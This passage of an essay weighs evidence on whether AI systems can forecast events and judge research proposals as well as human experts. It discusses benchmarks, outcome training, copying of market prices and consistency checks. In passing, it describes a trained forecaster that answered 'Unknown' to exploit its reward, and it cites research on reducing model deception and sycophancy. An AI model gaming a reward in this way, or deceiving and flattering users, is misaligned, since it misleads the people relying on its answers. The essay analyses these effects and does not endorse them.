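Good Judgment's other main objection is that models may be copying human forecasts. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question, and that price is a pooled human forecast, so a model that repeats it has not exceeded human judgment. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

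In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how well copying does under ForecastBench's scoring rule. Higher scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
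| Cassi | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better if they had repeated the market price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. The test was a little harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompt. Only Cassi and the superforecasters showed much sign of beating the market, and neither result would remain significant after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that it is fair to consider these two separately because other people had singled them out beforehand.

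The superforecasters also saw the market prices, so copying those prices can't explain why Cassi matched the superforecasters. But Cassi's access to the prices weakens the claim that AI systems could forecast as well without human forecasts to start from. It also makes it harder to tell how well they would forecast on questions that no market covers, which will include most of a research director's options.

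Even a weak forecaster can improve a strong one if it makes different mistakes. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of their four language models had an error about 25% higher than that outside forecast. Yet combining the models' forecasts with it reduced its error by 3.35%. To see why, let $e$ be the outside forecast minus the outcome, and $d$ the model's forecast minus the outside one. Moving the outside forecast a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the model's changes the average squared error to

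$$\mathbb{E}[(e + \lambda d)^2] = \mathbb{E}[e^2] + 2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[de] + \lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2].$$

If the model's forecast tends to be below the outside forecast when the outside forecast is too high, and above it when it is too low, $\mathbb{E}[de]$ is negative, and a small enough move from the outside forecast toward the model's improves accuracy. This is true however accurate the model is by itself. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the outside forecast first, the possible improvement fell by about half. So a director who wants a model's second opinion should get it before telling the model what her colleagues think. She would still need past outcomes, as Tiwari and colleagues did, to know how much weight to give that opinion.

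*AIA Forecaster* (2025) found something similar with a stronger system. The system's forecasts were less accurate than the consensus of heavily traded markets, but combining the two was more accurate than using the consensus alone.

### Where the outcome feedback came in

An AI forecaster could have reached this level by training on past outcomes, using a general model with a good scaffold, or copying human forecasts. The makers have disclosed enough to sort the forecasters roughly into these three groups.

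| System | Known sources of its forecasting ability |
|---|---|
| Metaculus's bot with GPT-5.1 | A general model with a simple prompt and a news summary |
| GreeneiBot2, winner in spring 2026 | General models with an elaborate scaffold |
| Cassi | An ensemble of models with a scaffold, plus market prices on ForecastBench |
| FutureSearch's agent | Development on a benchmark of resolved questions |
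| Torchcast, top of ForecastBench's early results in July 2026 | A scaffold with commercial models and some that the company trained itself |
| Mantic's fine-tuned model | Training on about 10,000 resolved questions |
| OpenForecaster8B | Training on about 52,000 resolved questions |

Better general models account for a large part of the progress. Metaculus has used much the same prompt for its own bots since 2024, so changes in their relative scores come mainly from the models. On its leaderboard, GPT-5.1 scored about 16 points higher than GPT-4o. In May 2026, the best of these simple bots still trailed professional forecasters by about the same number of points.

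Scaffolds closed some of the remaining gap. In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat the same model with a simple prompt by 5 to 11 points. Their makers could benefit from outcomes without training a model, because earlier tournaments had shown which designs scored well. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* describes this use of past outcomes more explicitly. Its agent, developed mostly on questions that had already resolved, ranked first of 163 bots during the summer 2026 tournament.

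Copying people seems to have helped less, apart from the use of market prices. Metaculus once tuned a prompt to bring a bot's forecasts closer to those of Metaculus's human forecasters. The tuned prompt matched their forecasts better than the original did, but in a live tournament it scored 2.76 points per question, against 4.71 for the original. There are several possible reasons, including out-of-date human forecasts, but this is the kind of failure to expect from an evaluator that learns from opinion.

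Training on outcomes has the clearest effect. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a joint post by Thinking Machines and the forecasting company Mantic, describes rewarding an open model, gpt-oss-120b, for putting more probability on what happened. The model's score on unseen Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general models of the time. Mantic's live tournament entries may not have used this model, so their results can't be credited to the training.

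Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, show how to obtain such outcomes in bulk. Waiting for new events would be far too slow, but a language model's knowledge stops at some date, so it can practise forecasting on later events that have already happened. Chandak and colleagues had one language model turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. Another model checked the questions and removed hints, leaving about 52,000 questions. Without this step, training made the forecaster worse, and over 40% of the selected questions had contained their own answers.

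These questions ask for a name or place instead of a yes or no, because a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly by luck and then learn from bad reasoning. The forecaster gives an answer and its confidence $q$ that the answer is right. A version of the Brier score rewards it with $1-(1-q)^2$ if it is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. If the model has a chance $c$ of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

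$$c\,\big(1-(1-c)^2\big) - (1-c)\,c^2 = c^2.$$

For a hard question where $c$ is 5%, the expected reward is only 0.0025, so the model gains almost nothing by giving a real answer. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for a right answer, which raises the expected reward at 5% to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on $q$, so the model still earns the most, on average, by reporting its confidence honestly. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

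The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on 302 unseen questions than an open model with 120 billion parameters. Its accuracy was competitive with that of much larger models, though not the best. Adding training questions kept improving the results in a test with another small model. This is evidence that outcome training works, but it doesn't show that such training is enough to beat experts, because Chandak and colleagues did not compare the model with human forecasters.

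AI forecasters owe much of their success to outcome feedback. They don't need feedback on the question they are forecasting, but many of them benefited from results on thousands of earlier ones. The simple Metaculus bots come closest to working without forecasting feedback, and they were well behind the professionals when more elaborate systems had nearly caught up. Some forecasting feedback can't be ruled out even for those bots, since the companies that make general models disclose little about their training.

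That is still good news for fields where feedback is slow but past cases are plentiful. A hospital or an insurer may have thousands of old decisions with known results. A research director could try the same method on old strategies, but a fair ten-year test would require a model trained only on text more than ten years old, and enough strategies whose success people could agree on.

### Conditional, distant and rare events

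Choosing a strategy requires *conditional* forecasts, such as how likely a breakthrough is if the institute hires twenty chemists. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at FRI told him in November 2026 that the systems were probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and FRI was preparing a new test.

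Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the director's question. Institutes that hire many chemists may have more breakthroughs because they were already richer. She needs to know what the hiring would cause, and she will never see the result of the option she rejects. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game about building an empire. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, so they can see the results of both options and measure what the decision caused. Success in the game would be only indirect evidence about research institutes.

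Evidence on distant events is also thin. The questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament all resolved within about five months. Chandak and colleagues tested forecasts of events up to 2028, but they could measure only whether the forecasts were consistent with one another, not whether they were accurate. Training reduced one kind of inconsistency by 44% and another by 19%.

Forecasts of AI progress give some reason for caution, even over short periods. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI did solve one of these famous mathematical problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which looks more like a shared bias than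 bad luck.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to score. A forecaster who gives a 0.1% chance to an event with a true chance of 1% underestimates the danger tenfold, but her expected Brier score is only 0.00008 worse than if she had said 1%. It would take about 2,000 such questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Human crowds are not a reliable guide here either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowds were accurate overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

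More capable models may even do worse on some of these questions. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the start of a simulated epidemic, in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure brought them down. The models had to forecast later values as a range, from a figure with a 10% chance of being too high to one with a 10% chance of being too low. The correlation between a model's general capability and the quality of its forecasts was −0.62. When growth was linear before the same kind of drop, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models had detected the exponential growth and extended it too far, which mostly raised the high end of their ranges.

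The same thing happened with COVID-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation, although Merrill and colleagues had picked episodes in which the trend was known to break. Their measles dataset is better evidence because it includes all 1,339 series from suitable outbreak seasons in the records from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

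Yes-or-no questions can miss this failure completely. Suppose two models both give a 30% chance that weekly cases will exceed 2,000, but one puts the high end of its range at 10,000 and the other at a million. If the real figure turns out to be 500, both get the same Brier score. Scoring the high end, with a penalty of a tenth of the overshoot, gives the first model a penalty of 950 and the second 99,950. This score weights enormous misses heavily, and a measure based on ratios would be less severe. But the difference would matter to a hospital that used the high end to decide how many beds to order.

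A director deciding whether to move into a fast-growing research field faces a similar question, since growth in funding and papers can also stop suddenly. She could give the model more context than Merrill and colleagues, whose main tests used unlabelled numbers. Context sometimes helped a lot. Telling models that the figures were COVID-19 cases in a particular country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Context made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models could identify the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its central forecast was about seven million times too high.

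## Does skill learned on checkable tasks carry over to judgments that cannot be checked?

Many of the best AI forecasters learned from thousands of questions whose outcomes were already known. Few fields have such a record, but a system may not need one in every field. If it learns to reason well in mathematics, programming and games, where feedback is plentiful, it might also reason well about research strategy, where there is almost none. A model that has solved thousands of hard problems has practised looking for unstated assumptions, dropping approaches that aren't working and checking conclusions before relying on them, and none of these habits is specific to mathematics. Employers assume a similar carryover when they hire mathematics graduates for non-mathematical jobs.

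The reply to this transfer argument is that only the method carries over. Good judgment also requires facts about the field and a sense of how much each fact matters. A logician could find a contradiction in a proposal for a new laboratory but wouldn't know whether to worry more about its inexperienced leader or its unproven instrument. She could learn the facts by reading, but learning how much each one matters is harder because it depends on how similar laboratories turned out.

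But language models are trained on many accounts of how other people's projects turned out, so they may have learned some of the weights too. The weights may also matter less than claimed, since a formula that weighted three measures equally easily beat Oregon's admissions committee.

### What training on mathematics improved

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer directly. They trained a raw language model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 competition math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained the same model on 5,000 open-ended requests, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project. A reward model trained on human preferences scored those answers.

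| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

The rise from 26.5 to 64.2 on Arena-Hard is weaker evidence for transfer than its size suggests. On this test, a larger language model chooses between each answer and one from an early version of GPT-4, so the score measures that model's preferences, not what would happen to someone who followed the advice. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the mathematics-trained model scored only 32.8. They didn't use that judge to score the original model, so it is unclear how much the score would have improved under it.

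The original model was also unusually easy to improve. It had learned to continue text, not to answer users, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran on until they hit the length limit. After mathematics training, only 3% did. When Yin and colleagues gave the same training to a Llama model that already knew how to follow instructions, its Arena-Hard score rose only from 26.0 to 27.2. Much of the first model's improvement probably came from learning to give a complete answer and stop. However, the Llama model also gained little in mathematics, so it had less new skill to transfer.

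More training on checkable tasks didn't help much beyond that. Training on questions from many fields, all with known answers, brought the 4-billion-parameter model to 65.9 on Arena-Hard. Another team's version of the model, trained on 46 times as many of these questions, reached 65.0.

The unchanged science score fits the idea that method transfers but facts don't. It is weak evidence, though, because the test has only 198 questions and two runs of another training recipe differed by 4 points on it.

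In the opposite direction, training on open-ended requests improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although only about 4% of the requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may recognise some correct reasoning. Alternatively, both kinds of training may mainly have brought out abilities the model already had. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model that learns something new in mathematics can use it elsewhere.

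### Research that comes with a score

AI research is a closer comparison to the director's problem, because some of it has clear measures of success and some doesn't. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems that public tests can measure. They had AI agents look for ways to make small language models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again.

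Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them. The agents' result was also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it probably overstates how good the method was (the optimizer's curse). If all 150 methods had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise too high. And a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the three to five tests for its problem. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.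 The agents could learn to avoid a zero by trial and error, but the researchers had only one attempt.

Still, on all ten problems, the top-scoring method also did better than no training on a further test the agents had never seen, so their improvements were not just noise. The results were no better when Chen and colleagues started agents from a researcher's idea instead of letting them choose their own direction. When a score is available within an hour, these agents don't seem to need much human judgment about where to start.

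Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, made a fairer comparison by letting people learn from results too. On eight AI research tasks, a person or a model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human attempt with less than half as much computing, a ratio of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is impressive because the human standard was the best of at least two expert attempts on each task, while the model's figure averaged several runs. Another recent model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a ratio of 1.7 (0.76 to 3.81), so it may not have been better than the experts.

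Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with quick feedback. Their result shows that a model can learn from experiments better than experts can, but a director choosing between ten-year programmes needs to know which is better before anyone has run an experiment.

### Research proposals that don't

Choosing between proposals is closer to her problem. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred.

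The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60% right, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would get 77%. Almost all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at carrying out practical tasks. Each model's margin of error is about ±10 points, so Fable 5's lead over chance is narrow.

Some of the models' mistakes are easy to identify. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite being instructed not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from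 the same question. The models may have learned to overweight answering the question from checkable tasks, where they are rewarded for answering exactly what was asked.

A model can also be good at hard problems and still show poor judgment in everyday use. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very intelligent but very unwise, able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what a user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the reactions he saw were also negative.

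Political science shows a similar split between designing studies and choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he did but mostly failed to choose better questions. The reply to the transfer argument predicts this, since designing a study depends more on general method and choosing a question depends more on knowing what has mattered in the field.

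But models aren't reliably good at judging method either. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether they can tell methodologically sound machine-learning proposals from unsound ones before anyone carries them out, and found a persistent bias towards optimism. Spotting an unsound method ought to be one of the first skills to transfer, so this result counts against even the modest form of the transfer argument.

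### Why agreement with experts isn't enough

Baig and colleagues measured agreement with experts because there was no better measure, but agreement can't show that a model judges better than the experts. Suppose the experts as a group favor one proposal in each pair, and each expert independently picks that proposal 87% of the time. Any two experts then agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13²), which matches the estimate for TASTE. A perfect judge's agreement with the experts would depend on how often the group favors the better proposal.

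| Who is being tested | Score if the group's lean is always right | Score if it is wrong on 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 77% | 77% |
| A perfect judge | 87% | 65% |
| A model that always follows the group's lean | 87% | 87% |

In the second case, the perfect judge scores lower than an ordinary expert, and a model that copies all of the group's mistakes scores highest. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which case applies. If a future model's score falls from 87% to 65%, the model might be getting worse, or it might have stopped sharing the experts' mistakes.

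There is no reason to think that Fable 5's 60% reflects better judgment than the experts'. A judge whose choice changes when the proposals swap places is making errors that the experts' blind spots can't explain. Telling better judgment from error will become a serious problem when models stop making such obvious mistakes but still disagree with experts.

### Waiting for results, or hiding them

The most direct test is to wait for the outcomes. An institute could record which of two programmes its experts would choose and which a model would choose, fund both, and see which programme did better. Funding both avoids the usual problem that nobody sees how the rejected option would have turned out. But if the experts picked the better programme 65% of the time and the model 75%, with unrelated errors, it would take about 170 pairs for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Very few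 institutes could run 340 ten-year programmes, and the model would be long obsolete by the end. Someone would also have to decide which programme in each pair had done better. The test is much more practical for projects that take a few months, though success with those would be only indirect evidence about ten-year choices.

Researchers can get an answer faster by hiding results that are already known. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, showed neuroscientists and language models two versions of a recent paper's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The models picked the real version about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. The models had no special training in predicting experiments, but training on a huge amount of scientific writing seems to have taught them how experiments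 of a given kind usually come out. This supports the transfer argument because it suggests that a model can learn some of a field's weights from written reports of other people's outcomes.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, got a less encouraging result for general models. They had models predict which of two AI research ideas would perform better on a set of published tests. The leading general models they tried did no better than guessing. A model they trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and gave a paper search tool was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set of questions about language processing, it scored 64% and a group of human experts scored 49%. The model beat the experts only after learning from outcomes in the same field. Today's general models are much stronger than those of 2025 and might do better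 without this training.

The two studies are compatible. Recognising which finding fits a body of research may depend mostly on knowing that research, while comparing two new methods requires weighing considerations that papers rarely discuss openly. Choosing between two programmes is more like comparing methods.

As with old forecasting questions, the model must not have seen the answers. Giving it only papers from before 2026 doesn't remove what it learned from later papers during training.

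What counts as the correct answer also matters. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models chose many of the same problems as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates a research community, so a brilliant approach that every researcher missed would count as a failure.

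Experts reviewed AI proposals alongside the human papers, without knowing which were which, to see whether the models had found such approaches. The AI proposals trailed the human papers most on expected chance of success, and those whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst. This is reasonable evidence that the unusual ideas were mostly weak rather than overlooked opportunities. But the experts were only estimating success, and people tend to underrate ideas far from what they know. A small trial of the strangest proposals would be more convincing than another round of reviews.

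Success on withheld answers can show that a system beats people at questions like those in the test. But the test can include only questions that have been answered. A research programme that nobody has tried has no result to check against, so the test leaves out many of the options a research director would most like to know about.

### Checking for contradictions

Contradictions can expose an error before any outcome is known, even to a person who couldn't have produced the right answer. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that couldn't all be right. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and a language model that forecast a sporting record getting worse over time, which is impossible. They also found an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony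 to his criminal record.

The order swap in TASTE works the same way. If a model gives the first proposal a 70% chance of being better, then gives the other proposal 70% when the order is swapped, at least one of the answers is wrong. A director could run this check on her own shortlist. She could also rewrite each proposal in a different style, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the team's city, and see whether the ranking changes.

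Passing these checks is little evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that calls every pair a tie would pass, but its verdicts would be useless. A judge that always favours the larger budget would also pass, since swaps and rewrites wouldn't change its rankings. Training a model to pass could make its judgments worse if it learned to apply a bad rule more strictly, as Goldberg's consistent but inaccurate psychologists did.

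Failing consistency checks doesn't prove that a system is worse than people. The chess engine could beat any human player despite its contradictions, and people often contradict themselves too. A comparison would have to run the same checks on experts, and even then it would measure only one source of error.

### Changing experts' minds

The remaining test uses the experts' own judgment after they have had time to think. Suppose a model ranks a proposal first and the experts rank it last, but after reading the model's reasons and looking for flaws, they decide that the model was right. If this happens often, and the experts rarely get the model to change its ranking by giving equally good reasons, the model is probably detecting things that they miss. Grandmasters made the same kind of concession when they came to appreciate Fischer's or Kasparov's ideas after somebody led them through the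 moves.

TASTE offers some evidence that reflection improves expert judgment, though only in certain cases. Among researchers who felt strongly confident, agreement with colleagues in a separate discussion pair rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after. Those colleagues hadn't heard the discussion, so partners persuading each other can't alone explain the rise. But across all levels of confidence, agreement fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion settled some disagreements that came from misreading a proposal, but many disagreements about what would work remained.

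Experts may also change their minds because an argument is persuasive rather than right. In the debates about detective stories, rhetorical tricks changed verdicts whether or not the tricks favoured the truth. To separate the two effects, researchers could have the model argue just as hard to different experts for the proposal it considers worse. If those experts change their minds as often, the test has measured persuasion. If the model's real choices win over many more experts, something besides eloquence contributed to the result.

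Even this control fails when the model and the experts share a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research on problems that are hard to supervise could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. People relying on that work would be confident in wrong conclusions. This risk is greater for a model trained to predict expert opinion, because it has learned to rate highly the arguments that convince experts.

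Reflection also cannot identify a system that is right when experts remain unconvinced. Alfred Wegener first presented his case for continental drift in 1912. Most geologists knew of it, but many rejected it until evidence from the sea floor changed their minds in the 1960s. A machine that had output that continental drift was correct in 1912 would have failed this test for about fifty years.
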